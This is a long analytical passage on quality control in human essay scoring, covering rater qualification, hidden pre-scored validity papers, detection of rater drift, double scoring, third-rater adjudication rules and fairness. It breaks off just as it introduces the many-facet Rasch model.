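In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, Raczynski (2014) isolated the effect of group discussion. He randomly assigned 66 raters on a state writing test in Georgia to train either as a group with an expert or at their own pace with one-to-one help. All 66 then scored the same 50 essays. The two methods were equally effective, although he had expected the group to do better because its members could learn from each other. This makes the extra cost of group sessions hard to justify on accuracy alone, at least when self-paced raters can still talk to a trainer.

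In the English survey, 52% of examiners named not meeting their team leader as a disadvantage of online training, and 48% named the lack of detailed discussion of the mark scheme. However, 70% liked choosing when to do the practice papers, and 63% liked not having to travel. Responding was voluntary, so these figures may not represent all examiners.

A programme can replace some of the lost discussion with prompt personal feedback. Among the English examiners, 56% received it after the practice papers and 90% after the qualification papers, but 8% received none at either stage. Feedback after practice is more useful for the qualification test because the examiner can still correct a misunderstanding before taking it. The 36 ETS raters surveyed for *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* wanted feedback that was immediate, short and specific about why a score was wrong. A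 phone call is probably better than an email because the rater can ask questions.

### Clear-cut or difficult papers

Rhode Island uses clear, typical papers to qualify raters. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend testing raters on the full range of responses they will meet in live scoring, including difficult ones.

The choice of papers can matter as much as the length of the set. A rater might match the reference score on 85% of clear papers and 55% of difficult ones. If half the live essays are difficult, her accuracy on them overall will be 70%. She has a 95% chance of passing a set of ten clear papers but only a 65% chance of passing one with five clear and five difficult papers, so a programme that uses only clear papers will admit more raters like her.

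But difficult papers are also the most likely to have a wrong or debatable reference score. Suppose two of the ten papers have the wrong score. A rater who would otherwise match 80% of the scores now has to match seven of the remaining eight to pass, unless she makes the same mistake as the committee. Her chance of passing drops from 88% to about 50%.

A mixed set would work if the programme chose the difficult essays carefully. Raczynski had experts score each essay independently before they agreed on a final score, and he used the largest gap between their independent scores to estimate how hard the essay would be to score. A programme could do the same and leave out essays with large gaps. It could still include essays that trainees often get wrong but on which the experts independently agreed, such as a short essay with a strong argument. Both qualification sets would also need the same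 mix, since a rater who fails a hard first set and passes an easy second one may not have improved.

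## Hiding pre-scored papers in live scoring

Raters know when they are taking a qualification test, and they take it before they have spent weeks reading essays on the same question. To check how they score during routine work, programmes mix pre-scored essays, called validity papers, into their live scoring. Exam boards in England call this seeding. Curcin (2010), in *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement*, reports that England's rules already required boards to compare each examiner's on-screen marking with a senior examiner's at regular intervals, and that boards generally used seeds to do so.

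### How seeding works

Once senior staff have chosen the pre-scored papers and agreed on their scores, the scoring software has to show them just like live papers, with the same layout, the same screen for entering a score, and no comments or earlier marks. Even a small difference, such as a typed copy among handwritten scans, would reveal them. Data Recognition Corporation, an American scoring contractor, says in its *Handscoring Requirements and Process* that its scorers cannot tell pre-scored papers from live ones. A programme could check this by asking raters, once scoring ends, to pick out the pre-scored papers from a mixed batch.

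English boards mix validity papers in at random, because a rater could find them by counting if they were every twentieth paper. Raters in Rhode Island in 2025 and in the large American programme of 2017 received validity papers at a rate of 5% of the responses they scored, and Rhead and colleagues describe about 5% as typical in England. But nobody seems to have shown that 5% is the best rate. In *Identifying Errant Markers*, Pinot de Moira (2010) describes British exam boards' decisions about sampling rates as largely pragmatic.

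When the rater enters a score, the software stores it next to the reference score. Ofqual's *Quality of marking* (2021), a guide to the data that exam boards must submit, lists what the record should contain: the examiner's mark, the definitive mark, the date and time, the examiner's identity and seniority, and the tolerance in force at that moment. From this record, the board can calculate the signed difference (the rater's score minus the reference score), which is negative when the rater is severe.

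In Rhode Island, raters and the scoring leadership receive automated messages every day about the raters' performance. The leadership can also open more detailed reports to decide who needs retraining or should stop scoring.

Seeding has an advantage over an ordinary supervisor's check because the rater's score and the reference score are independent. Team leaders who review an examiner's marks are more likely to agree with them, according to Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018). However, seeding corrects few scores directly, since most papers in a rater's queue are not seeds. Pinot de Moira concluded that its main use is finding examiners who need retraining.

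### Single answers, whole scripts and daily tests

Exam boards in England seed either single answers or whole scripts, depending on how they distribute the marking. Seeding single answers tests examiners more often. At a rate of 5%, an examiner who marks 3,000 answers to one question gets 150 seeds, while an examiner who marks 300 whole scripts gets 15. It also lets the board stop an examiner from marking a question she misjudges while she continues with others.

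Seeding whole scripts is more common in subjects with long essays. It shows how far an examiner's errors add up across a student's paper, but a script's total can hide errors that cancel out. If a paper has two essays worth 27 marks each, and an examiner gives 4 marks too many for one and 4 too few for the other, her total still matches the definitive mark. A board that seeds whole scripts therefore needs to compare the marks for each question too.

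Preparing essay seeds is also slow. Pinot de Moira points out that senior examiners have to mark them before most marking can begin, when time is already short. Boards sometimes have a second examiner mark a sample of essays instead. Ofqual says preparing seeds may not be worthwhile in subjects with few students.

In some systems, examiners must also mark several seeds within tolerance each time they log on, before they can start live marking. The Welsh exam board WJEC uses a similar test. Its *Marking of examination scripts* requires examiners to mark eight seeds for each question before they begin marking, and they then meet more seeds throughout.

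Ofqual's data guide classifies daily qualification items separately from hidden seeds. A board should also keep their results separate, because an examiner will probably take more care when she knows she must pass a test to start work. If she gets 90% of five qualification items right on average, but only 60% of ten hidden seeds, her combined accuracy is 70%, which makes her live marking look better than it is.

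### How many papers it takes to notice a change

Suppose a rater scores 200 essays a day and therefore meets ten validity papers. Partway through the season, she becomes more severe:

| Her score minus the reference score | Share of validity papers before | Share of validity papers after |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 35% |
| 0 | 80% | 60% |
| +1 | 10% | 5% |
| Mean signed difference | 0 | −0.3 |

The programme could notice this either from her exact agreement, which falls from 80% to 60%, or from her mean signed difference, which falls from 0 to −0.3. In both cases, it needs enough papers to tell a real change from bad luck. A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm if she has not changed and an 80% chance of noticing if she has. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842. For exact agreement, the number of papers needed is:

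*n* = [1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 29

The programme would investigate her if she matched the reference score on 19 or fewer of 29 papers. A rater who is still 80% accurate has a 5% chance of doing that badly, and one whose accuracy has fallen to 60% has a 79% chance.

For the signed difference, the calculation also needs the standard deviation, which is about 0.5 in this example (0.45 before the change and 0.56 after it):

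*n* = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5 ÷ 0.3]² ≈ 17

Here the programme would investigate if her average over 17 papers was more than about 0.2 points below the reference scores.

The time this takes depends on the seeding rate:

| Seeding rate | Validity papers a day | Days to notice from exact agreement | Days to notice from the signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
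| 5% | 10 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 20 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

At 5%, the rater would score about 580 essays before the programme noticed the change if it tracked exact agreement, but only about 340 if it tracked the signed difference. Exact agreement is slower because it counts scores that are too high and scores that are too low as the same kind of miss. In this example, her severe errors more than tripled while her generous errors halved, and exact agreement reflects only the total. A programme that accepted any score within one point would not notice the change, because all her scores are within one point before and after it.

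But the mean signed difference cannot replace exact agreement, because random errors in both directions cancel out. So a programme should use the signed difference to look for severity and leniency, and exact agreement to look for other kinds of error. Using both tests raises the chance of a false alarm to at most 10%.

It should also calculate the signed difference for each rater separately. In Rhead and colleagues' 2015 data on physics seeds, examiners gave the definitive mark 94.7% of the time. They were too severe on 59,683 answers and too generous on 56,758. That near balance could still hide harsh and lenient examiners whose errors offset each other.

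Results from a single day are too noisy to rely on, as with a ten-paper qualification set. If a programme required at least seven exact matches out of ten every day, a rater with a true accuracy of 80% would have a 72% chance of falling short at least once in ten days. But an average over the whole season changes too slowly. If her accuracy fell from 80% to 60% after 200 validity papers, her season average would still be about 77% after 29 more. The programme could instead look at her latest 20 or 30 validity papers, or use a statistical model of drift.

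### What research on validity papers has found

In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, Palermo attributed only 3% of the variation in accuracy to differences between raters. This figure understates how much raters matter, because chance heavily affects the outcome of any one paper, while a rater's tendencies affect every paper she scores. If nearly all misses are by one point, Palermo's estimates imply that an average rater misses about 16 papers in 100, and a rater one standard deviation less accurate misses about 22. About 34 raters in 100 would miss on a response one standard deviation harder than average.

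A rater's results therefore depend a good deal on which validity papers she gets. Suppose two raters each match the reference score on six papers out of ten, but other raters match it 65% of the time on the first rater's papers and 90% of the time on the second's. An average rater would match six or fewer nearly half the time on the first set, but only about 1% of the time on the second. Programmes should compare raters with others who scored the same papers, instead of applying one pass mark to every set.

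Palermo also estimated how much several other factors mattered. The following table converts the estimates into misses per 100 papers, again assuming that nearly all misses are by one point:

| Comparison | Extra misses per 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Writing tasks instead of research tasks | 4.4 |
| Answers from grades 3–5 instead of grades 6–8 | 2.5 |
| Raters who gave a score more than one point off while qualifying | 2.0 |
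| Evening shifts instead of day shifts | 1.2 |
| Scoring centres instead of remote work | No clear difference |

The research tasks had a rubric for each question, while the writing tasks used more general ones, which may be why raters found the writing tasks harder. Evening raters worked shorter shifts and may also have been tired after another job. The difference is too small to justify ending evening shifts, but a programme might send its hardest papers to raters during the day.

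Raters who made a large error while qualifying were slightly less accurate afterwards, which gives some support to rules like Rhode Island's that ban such errors. These raters had failed one qualification set but passed another. Palermo had no results for raters who failed both sets, so the full difference could be larger.

Some features of the writing, including sophisticated vocabulary and varied sentence structure, also made responses harder to score. Palermo recommends that validity papers include these features. However, the text features, type of task and grade together explained only 13% of the differences between responses, so a programme also needs to see how raters score papers in order to choose hard ones.

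*The interrelations of features of questions* reports that, in all five subjects studied, the time a panel spent discussing an answer and how contentious the discussion was strongly predicted how well examiners later agreed with the panel's mark. If the programme records such discussions when its committee sets the scores, it can use them to estimate how hard a paper is to score before any rater sees it.

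*Seeds of Doubt* (Pinot de Moira, 2013) analysed 52,991 marks on seeds from AQA, an English exam board. As in Ofqual's data, examiners' marks differed more from the definitive mark on questions worth more marks. The average difference grew by about 0.07 marks for each extra mark available. Most of the unexplained variation (61.1%) was between individual marked responses, not between questions or exam papers. But the analysis did not separate the effects of examiners from those of responses, so some of that variation may come from harsh or careless examiners.

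None of this shows how much seeding improves scoring, because all these raters were given seeded papers. Rhead and colleagues found that the consistency of marking in England stayed roughly the same between 2013 and 2017. Seeding may have prevented a decline or made little difference. A programme could test this by randomly varying the seeding rate across teams and comparing their accuracy on the same live essays, which senior staff would score afterwards.

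### Papers that raters recognise

A rater who recognises a validity paper can remember the right score. Rhead and colleagues warn that this may happen when a rater receives feedback on a validity paper, including its definitive mark, and later sees the same paper again.

Repeats are hard to avoid with a small pool. The programme Palermo studied had 15,087 validity responses for 432 questions, or about 35 per question. A rater who scored ten a day on one question would see all 35 in three and a half days. Avoiding repeats over a 20-day season would require 200 validity responses for that question.

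Real changes in accuracy are also much harder to notice when raters recognise validity papers. Suppose a rater's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%, but she remembers the right score for a third of the validity papers. Her measured accuracy is then about 73%, and the programme would need about 240 papers instead of 29 to notice the fall. At ten papers a day, that would take 24 working days.

To check whether a rater is remembering scores, a programme can compare her accuracy the first time she sees a paper with her accuracy on later occasions. If she does much better on repeats but no better on new papers, she is probably remembering the scores. Ofqual's data guide makes this comparison possible by asking boards to include every time an examiner marked the same seed. Programmes can replace the papers that raters have seen most often. They should also retire a validity paper for any rater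 who has discussed it with her team leader.

Some English systems may also test senior examiners on seeds whose definitive marks they helped to set. These examiners will look unusually accurate on those seeds, but not necessarily on others. The data that boards send to Ofqual include each examiner's seniority but not who set the definitive mark, so an analyst cannot remove only the affected results. Boards should record who set each definitive mark and keep the seed out of those examiners' queues.

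### Papers that differ from live work

Staff may choose clear papers as the pre-scored ones because the scores are easy to defend. In the seeding system that Pinot de Moira modelled in 2010, the pre-scored papers were clear examples of a particular score. But if raters begin to misjudge difficult essays, their results on clear papers may not show it. Suppose a rater still scores 90% of clear papers correctly, but her accuracy on difficult papers falls from 60% to 20%. If half of the live essays are difficult, her accuracy on live essays falls from 75% to 55%. If only one pre-scored paper in ten is difficult, her accuracy on pre-scored papers falls only from 87% to 83%.

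It is a warning sign if raters start to agree less often on live essays that two people score, while their accuracy on validity papers stays high. Some gap between the two measures is normal, because two raters can differ from the reference score in opposite directions, so the programme has to look for a change in the gap. In Pinot de Moira's simulation of a 27-mark essay, an ordinary examiner was more than 2 marks away from the senior examiner 47% of the time, while two ordinary examiners were more than 2 marks apart 62% of the time.

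Rhead and colleagues warn that a pool that starts out balanced can become too easy if staff remove useful papers because many raters score them incorrectly. Ofqual excludes retired seeds from the data it collects, so outside analysts would not see them. Before removing a paper, senior staff should record whether its reference score was wrong or the paper was just hard to score.

A random pool of validity papers can also leave out rare types of response. If 1% of students answer an essay question with a poem, a random pool of 35 validity papers has a 70% chance of containing no poems. A rater who scores 200 essays a day would then see about two poems a day, and she could score all of them wrongly while scoring every validity paper correctly. With 74,000 answers, about 740 students would be affected.

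Staff can add rare types of response deliberately, but they cannot predict all of them. Curcin notes that students can always answer in unexpected ways, however tightly a question limits the acceptable answers. Programmes therefore need to identify new types as raters encounter them. In the programme Palermo studied, raters could send a puzzling response to their team leader with a note. If several raters send similar responses, senior staff can agree on how to score them and add examples to the validity pool. Data Recognition Corporation also gives raters short recalibration sets on particular types of response that come up during live scoring.

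Raters can seem to get worse if new validity papers are harder than the old ones. The programme should report results on the new papers separately until enough raters have scored them to show how difficult they are.

### The cost of seeding

Each validity paper takes paid time that a rater could have spent scoring a live essay. For a question with 74,000 answers, a 5% seeding rate adds about 3,700 readings, and a 10% rate adds about 7,400. Senior staff also need time to find and score the validity papers. If money or time is short, a programme could give new raters more validity papers and reduce the rate for those with a long accurate record.

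Pinot de Moira's simulation shows how much the seeding rate matters when the rule for flagging examiners stays the same. Each simulated examiner marked 500 answers to the 27-mark essay question:

| Seeding rate | Seeds per examiner | Flagged after one mark more than 6 away | Flagged after three marks more than 6 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 100% | 73% |
| 5% | 25 | 91% | 15% |
| 2% | 10 | 46% | 0% |
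| 1% | 5 | 18% | 0% |

She presents these figures as the probability of identifying an errant examiner, but the simulation drew every examiner's errors from the same distribution, so the table gives the chance of flagging a typical examiner from the study behind the simulation. A higher figure is therefore not always better. When the limit was 2 marks and one miss was enough for a flag, the system flagged essentially everyone, even at a seeding rate of 1%. A board that cut its seeding rate from 10% to 5% to save money, but kept the three-miss rule, would flag far fewer examiners even though their marking was no better. It should set the rule according to how many seeds each examiner will mark, and check how often the rule would flag accurate examiners.

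## Double scoring and third-rater adjudication

In double-blind scoring, two raters score the same essay without knowing each other's scores. This tests raters on ordinary live essays, whereas validity papers test them only on essays that senior staff chose in advance. If the two scores differ widely, a third reader often adjudicates, a step that some programmes call resolution or arbitration.

### Scoring every essay twice, or only a sample

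A programme has to have every essay read twice to give every student a more reliable score, but a sample is enough for monitoring raters. In 2017, MCAS had two raters score every high school response but only 10% of responses in grades 3 to 8. The Rhode Island Department of Education reports that scoring leaders used the state's 10% sample in 2025 to decide which raters needed retraining. *Reading Interrater Reliability* reports that the 2000 US national assessment double-scored 25% of responses, also for monitoring.

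Double scoring even 10% of essays provides a lot of information about each rater. For every 100 essays, raters make 110 readings, and 20 of those are of double-scored essays. A rater who scores 200 essays a day therefore shares about 36 of them with another rater.

Suppose a rater becomes more severe and her scores fall by 0.3 points on average, as in the earlier example. A programme would need about 34 double-scored essays to detect the change, twice the number of validity papers it would need, because the other raters' errors add noise. But she and other raters would both score 34 essays within a day, whereas the validity papers would take 1.7 days at a seeding rate of 5%. Like any comparison between raters, double scoring cannot reveal a change that the whole team shares.

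### Why agreement is not accuracy

A simple model helps to show what two scores can reveal. Suppose each rater gives the reference score 75% of the time. Otherwise she is one point off, and she is as likely to be too high as too low. Also suppose that the two raters' errors are unrelated. Over 1,600 papers, we would expect:

| Result | Papers | Share | Gap between the scores | Error in their average |
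|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters are right | 900 | 56% | 0 | 0 |
| One is right and the other is a point off | 600 | 38% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are a point off in the same direction | 50 | 3% | 0 | 1 |
| Both are a point off in opposite directions | 50 | 3% | 2 | 0 |

The raters give the same score to 950 papers, so exact agreement is 59%. This is close to the 61% and 57% on Rhode Island's two reading questions in 2025. We would expect agreement of around 60% from raters who are right three quarters of the time.

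More generally, if each rater's accuracy is *p*, then:

Exact agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² ÷ 2

Two raters who are each 70% accurate would agree on only 53.5% of papers. To agree on 70%, they would each have to be about 83% accurate. MCAS listed both double-blind scores and pre-scored papers among the measures for its daily standard of 70% exact agreement. In this model, that standard is much harder to meet against another rater's score than against the reference score.

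The formula gives accuracy from agreement only if the raters' errors are unrelated. Suppose training misled all the raters about one kind of essay that makes up 20% of the papers, so that their scores for it are centred one point too high. Exact agreement would still be 59%, but accuracy would fall from 75% to 62.5%.

Measuring accuracy therefore requires a standard from outside the pair. In *Rater agreement, error, and accuracy*, Wind had a committee of experts set this standard by scoring 365 essays from Georgia's high school writing test that 20 of the test's raters had also scored. A programme could have experts score a small sample of its double-scored essays, including some on which the raters agreed.

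### Four rules for combining scores

Suppose two raters give an essay a 2 and a 5 on a six-point scale. The programme could average the two scores, or it could ask for a third reading. If it does, it could average all three scores, keep the two that are closest together, or let an expert's score replace both originals. The following table shows the final score under each rule, depending on whether the third reader gives the essay a 4 or a 3:

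| Rule | Third reader gives a 4 | Third reader gives a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the first two scores | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average all three scores | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Average the two closest scores | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Replace both scores with the third reader's | 4 | 3 |

If the pass mark is 4 and the third reader gives a 4, the student fails under the first two rules and passes under the others. When the programme keeps the two closest scores, a one-point change in the third reading moves the final score by two points, because that reading determines which original score is dropped.

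The best rule for resolving a disagreement depends on why the raters disagreed. If one rater misread the essay, that score should not count, so it makes sense to keep the two closest scores or use an expert's. If both were slightly wrong in opposite directions, averaging cancels out their errors. Replacing both scores with an expert's also relies entirely on one person's judgement, which is risky because Benton found that the average mark from several junior examiners was often a better predictor than a senior examiner's definitive mark.

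In *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000) compared four common rules for resolving rater disagreements, which testing agencies had reported in a national survey. The choice of rule affected how reliable the final scores appeared, with some rules artificially inflating reliability, and could also affect the percentage of papers that passed. A programme should therefore choose its rule before it sees the scores, and a state that changes its rule should check whether that change alone has altered its pass rate.

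The rule that produces more reliable scores isn't necessarily the best one. Elosua Oliden compared averaging with using a third rater on a writing test used in a professional setting. Scores settled by the third rater were more reliable but less consistent with the assumption that the test measures a single ability.

### What a third reading can correct

In the model, adjudication cannot correct the scores on the 50 papers where both raters are wrong in the same direction, because nothing distinguishes them from the 900 papers where both are right. To find them, the programme would have to re-read all 950 papers, and only one in 19 would need a different score.

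Real programmes have a similar problem. Myford and Wolfe (2002), in *When raters disagree, then what*, examined third-rater adjudication in the April 1997 scoring of the Test of Spoken English and concluded that it often misses anomalous ratings and is not enough on its own to control quality. They recommended adding a fit analysis, which uses a statistical model to flag unlikely-looking sets of ratings so that experts can review them before the programme reports scores.

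A third reading also doesn't help on the 50 papers where the raters are two points apart. If an essay deserves a 4 and the raters give it a 3 and a 5, the average is already 4, so even an expert who never made a mistake would only match it. A third rater who is just as accurate as the first two has a 75% chance of giving a 4, which leaves the final score at 4 (assuming the programme averages all three scores when no two are closest). But if she gives a 5, the two closest scores are both 5 and the final score is a point too high, and if she gives a 3, it is a point too low. So on about 12 of the 50 papers, the third reading replaces a correct score with a wrong one.

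A third reading is more useful on the 600 papers where the raters are one point apart, since their average is half a point off. Keeping the two closest scores would reduce the mean absolute error from 0.5 to 0.125 points. But the gain per reading is small, and there are many such papers. For the Rhode Island reading question with about 74,000 answers, scoring every answer twice would add 74,000 readings, and a third reading of every disagreement would add about 30,000 more.

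Third readings help most when a rater has badly misread an essay, a case the model leaves out. Suppose an essay deserves a 5, and one rater gives it a 5, but the other misses the second page and gives it a 1. Their average is 3, two points too low. If a third rater reads the essay and the programme keeps the two closest scores, the mean size of the error falls to 0.125 points. This reduction of nearly 1.9 points is five times the reduction for an essay on which the raters were one point apart.

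A programme that averages its scores could therefore save money by adjudicating only gaps of three or more points. Before adopting that rule, it should have experts re-read a sample of papers with two-point gaps to check that most of the averages are right.

It is hard to tell how common bad misreadings are. On Rhode Island's grade 4 reading question, 5.9% of pairs were more than one point apart. When set to match the question's exact agreement of 57.1%, the model predicts only 3.6%. Some of the excess may come from misreadings, but some may come from pairing harsh raters with lenient ones, who are also more likely to end up two points apart. On the grade 3 question, the actual figure was 3.2%, only slightly above the model's prediction of 2.8%.

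### The Massachusetts rule

Under the 2017 MCAS rules for grades 3 to 8, if two scores were one point apart, the higher one became the final score. If they were further apart, the response went to a third reader, a team leader or supervisor, whose score replaced both. If the scores on any trait of an essay were more than a point apart, the third reader scored every trait.

The high school composition used a different rule because the student's score on each trait was the sum of two scores. When the raters disagreed by more than a point, the programme added the supervisor's score to the original score it matched or, if it matched neither, to one that was a point away. This could give the supervisor's judgement far too much weight. Suppose the raters gave a 4 and a 1 for language conventions, scored from 1 to 4. A 3 from the supervisor would make the total 7 (3 + 4), while a 2 would make it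 3 (2 + 1). A one-point difference in the supervisor's score would therefore change the total by four points on a scale from 2 to 8.

For topic development, the supervisor's score could still differ by more than a point from both raters' scores, for example if the raters gave a 6 and a 2 and the supervisor gave a 4. In that case, a senior specialist scored the essay, and the programme doubled the specialist's score.

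MCAS also used arbitration to monitor raters. If more than 10% of a rater's double-scored responses went to arbitration, senior staff had to counsel, retrain or dismiss her. This limit is a weak check on severity. If the other raters behave as in the model, a rater whose errors are all one point would have to be wrong on 80% of papers before 10% of her scores were two points from her partner's. She would probably fail the daily standard for exact agreement much sooner.

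### Whether adjudication makes scores more consistent

A Pennsylvania study of more than 1,500 students, who each wrote four essays, provides unusually good evidence on adjudication. Two separate teams of three raters scored every essay on five traits, each on a scale of 1 to 4. Each team therefore had a third rater's score for any essay that a rule might send to adjudication. In *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, Hill (2001) could apply the same rule to each team's scores and check whether the results matched.

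He first compared no adjudication with a third reading whenever two raters disagreed on any trait:

| Measure of consistency between the two teams | No adjudication | Every disagreement adjudicated |
|---|---|---|
| Essays needing a third reading | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the teams' total scores | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average difference between total scores | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Total scores within 2 points of each other | 56% | 68% |
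| Essays that passed with one team and failed with the other | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Many essays needed a third reading because each was scored on five traits. If raters agree on 73% of traits and their disagreements are unrelated, they will disagree on at least one trait in 79% of essays.

The only large improvement was in the share of total scores within 2 points of each other, and most of it was an artifact. Adjudication left nearly every essay with an even total, so the teams' totals could rarely differ by exactly 3 points. When Hill rounded up the odd totals in the group without adjudication, that group's share rose from 56% to 64%. He concluded that the study did not justify recommending adjudication in general. Per 1,000 essays, 790 third readings prevented about seven conflicting pass or fail decisions.

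Hill then tried using third readings only where they might change whether a student passed. To pass, an essay needed 25 out of 40 points from the two raters combined. One rule sent an essay to a third rater when the first two disagreed on whether it passed, and let the third decide. This required third readings of 18% of essays, and 13% still passed with one team and failed with the other. Another rule sent essays with totals of 21 to 24 to a third rater and added the two highest scores. It required third readings of 19%, and the teams still disagreed on 12%. Without adjudication, the teams disagreed on 18% if both raters had to pass the essay and 14% if only one did.

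Basing the decision on three essays instead of one helped much more. The teams then disagreed about 8% or 9% of students, with or without adjudication. The number ranged only from 146 to 150 out of 1,719 across the five rules Hill tested on three essays. Having students write more essays therefore seems better than reading one essay more often, although it takes more of the students' time.

Some of these rules were also more lenient. Re-reading only the essays just below the pass mark and keeping the two highest scores can reverse a failure caused by bad luck, but leaves passes caused by good luck unchecked. In the analysis of three essays, the share of students who failed with both teams fell from 21% without adjudication to between 18% and 20% with it.

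A programme that focuses on the pass mark also needs fewer second readings. Suppose the pass mark is 4 and raters are never more than a point off, as in the model. An essay with a first score of 2 deserves at most a 3, and one with a first score of 5 deserves at least a 4, so the pass or fail decision is already right for both. Only essays with a first score of 3 or 4 need a second reading. In practice, the range has to be wider because raters are sometimes off by more than a point.

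The Performance Assessment for School Leaders gives a response a second rating only if the first falls in a range where another rating would make the pass or fail decision considerably more reliable. Miao, Sinharay and colleagues (2023) evaluated these ranges with two statistical methods in *Evaluating Targeted Double Scoring for the Performance Assessment for School Leaders* and found them effective. Targeted double scoring is less suitable for a state test that reports several grades, because there are more boundaries and more students will be near one.

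### Reliability measured after adjudication

Adjudication can make raters look much more consistent than they were. *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability* (Szafran, 2017) describes an American university whose staff scored 113 student assignments on five aspects of writing. If two raters were more than a point apart on an aspect, a third rater scored it, and the university usually averaged the two closest scores. It then calculated reliability from the remaining scores using the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters agree about how papers differ and close to 0 when they do not.

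On one aspect, reliability was 0.69 after adjudication but only 0.09 between the original raters. The average across all five aspects was 0.67 after adjudication and 0.31 before. Szafran applied the same adjudication procedure to random numbers and got an average reliability of 0.64, so the university's 0.67 was hardly better than chance.

The university had thrown away many of the scores that showed disagreement and kept those that happened to be close. In the model, too, if the programme keeps the two closest scores, every remaining pair is within one point, although 3% of the original pairs were further apart. When the first two scores in the model are two points apart and a third rater's score exactly matches one of them, both matching scores are wrong.

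Szafran's solution is to report the reliability of the original two raters. This is the right way to judge the raters, but it may understate the quality of the final scores, since a third reading can correct a bad misreading. To measure the reliability of the final scores fairly, a programme could copy the Pennsylvania study and have a second team repeat the whole process, including adjudication, on a sample of essays. In Pennsylvania, the correlation between the teams was the same with and without adjudication. A programme that can afford it could also have three people score every essay and calculate reliability from all three scores, as Szafran suggests.

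### Adjudicators who know the earlier scores

An adjudicator who can see the earlier scores may be influenced by them. Little research seems to measure this directly, but in the hard-to-mark study for Ofqual, examiners who could see an earlier mark usually kept it. An adjudicator sees two conflicting scores, so she might instead choose the one from the more experienced rater or settle on a score between them.

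The simplest solution is to hide the first two scores from the adjudicator. Pearson, which scored grades 3 to 8 in Massachusetts in 2017, used a blind third reading. However, an adjudicator who receives only disputed papers can still guess that the first two scores differ and that a middle score is safe. A programme could prevent this by mixing in papers on which the first two raters agreed. Those papers would also show how often raters agree on a wrong score, which adjudicating only disputed papers cannot reveal.

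Hiding the scores has a drawback. A supervisor who knows that one rater gave an essay a 1 and the other a 5 might look for a page that one of them missed. She can still do this if the software shows her the earlier scores after she has entered her own. The programme should keep her original score on record so that it can check how often she changes her score and in which direction.

### Fairness when only some essays have two scores

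If a programme double-scores 10% of essays and resolves the disagreements, the students who wrote those essays go through a different scoring process from everyone else. In *The Quest for Consistency*, Palermo argues that this is unfair, citing the American professional standards for testing, which call for comparable treatment of test takers. In his example, two students write equally good answers. One answer happens to get a second reading, the raters give it a 0 and a 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. The other answer is read only once and gets a 0.

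The size of the advantage depends on the rule. The following table applies the Massachusetts rule for grades 3 to 8 to the model, assuming that the supervisor is always right:

| Final score | Essays read once | Essays read twice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75% | 78% |
| One point too high | 12.5% | 20% |
| One point too low | 12.5% | 1.6% |

Students whose essays are read by two people are only one eighth as likely to get a score that is too low as students whose essays are read by one. On average, they gain about 0.19 points. Almost all of this gain comes from the rule that the higher of two adjacent scores stands, since the second reading improves accuracy by only three percentage points. Every student had the same chance of being selected for a second reading, but that doesn't help a student who fails by a point because she wasn't selected.

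Averaging the two scores would remove the gain, because errors in each direction would still balance out. *An Interesting Problem in the Estimation of Scoring Reliability* (Livingston, 2003) describes a ten-exercise assessment that averaged scores this way, with a random subset of responses to each exercise rated a second time. Spreading the second ratings across many exercises also makes treatment more equal. At a rate of 20%, the average candidate would have two responses rated twice, and only 11% of candidates would have none. But on a test with one essay, a student whose essay was read twice would still get a more precise score than one whose essay was read once.

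A programme could also use the second scores only to monitor raters and let the first score stand. This treats all students equally, but the programme then knowingly reports some scores that are probably wrong. Palermo instead suggests cancelling scores that clearly contain an error, such as a pair more than a point apart, and rescoring the response. He also suggests rescoring responses marked by raters who do badly on validity papers, which can help students outside the double-scored sample.

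Cancelling discrepant pairs still treats students slightly unequally, because the programme finds those pairs only in the double-scored sample. If 10% of essays are double-scored and 3% of those have a gap of two points or more, this affects about 220 of the 74,000 answers. Leaving known misreadings uncorrected would harm some of those students without helping anyone else.

Palermo's other options are to double-score and resolve every response or to adjust scores statistically for differences between raters. Double-scoring everything is the fairest option but the most expensive. Statistical adjustment avoids most of the extra readings. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* says that rater models could produce scores that account for raters' errors, but warns that these methods are more complex than agreement statistics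 and need more research. They could correct for a consistently severe rater, but not for a rater who missed a page of a response.

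## Detecting drift during a scoring season

A programme can correct the effects of drift only if it notices the drift while there is still time to rescore the essays. *Problems in stabilizing the judgment process* (Quellmalz, 1980) uses "drift" for a rater's gradual departure from the agreed criteria within one scoring session and "scale instability" for differences between sessions. Later researchers often call both drift.

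### What a running average misses

The simplest monitor is a running average of a rater's signed differences on her latest 20 or so validity papers. It needs only a spreadsheet, but it responds slowly to changes. If she gets ten validity papers a day and suddenly starts scoring 0.3 points lower, the average will fall by only 0.15 after one day, because half the papers in it are still from before the change.

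The average also depends on which validity papers a rater gets. She can't be too severe on an essay that deserves the lowest score. If she scores other essays 0.3 points too low on average, and half of this week's validity papers deserve the lowest score, her average will be about −0.15. Next week it may fall to −0.3 only because none of the papers deserve the lowest score.

Some changes don't affect the average. If a rater develops central tendency, scoring weak essays too high and strong essays too low, her errors can cancel out. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes such a rater on an American teacher certification test with scores from 1 to 6. The rater gave no 1s in nearly every administration, was lenient at the bottom of the scale, and was strict about giving a 6. A programme could catch this by keeping separate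 averages for low-scoring and high-scoring validity papers, but each average would then be based on fewer papers.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model separates a rater's severity from the quality of the essays she happened to read. It gives the odds of one score over the next lower score:

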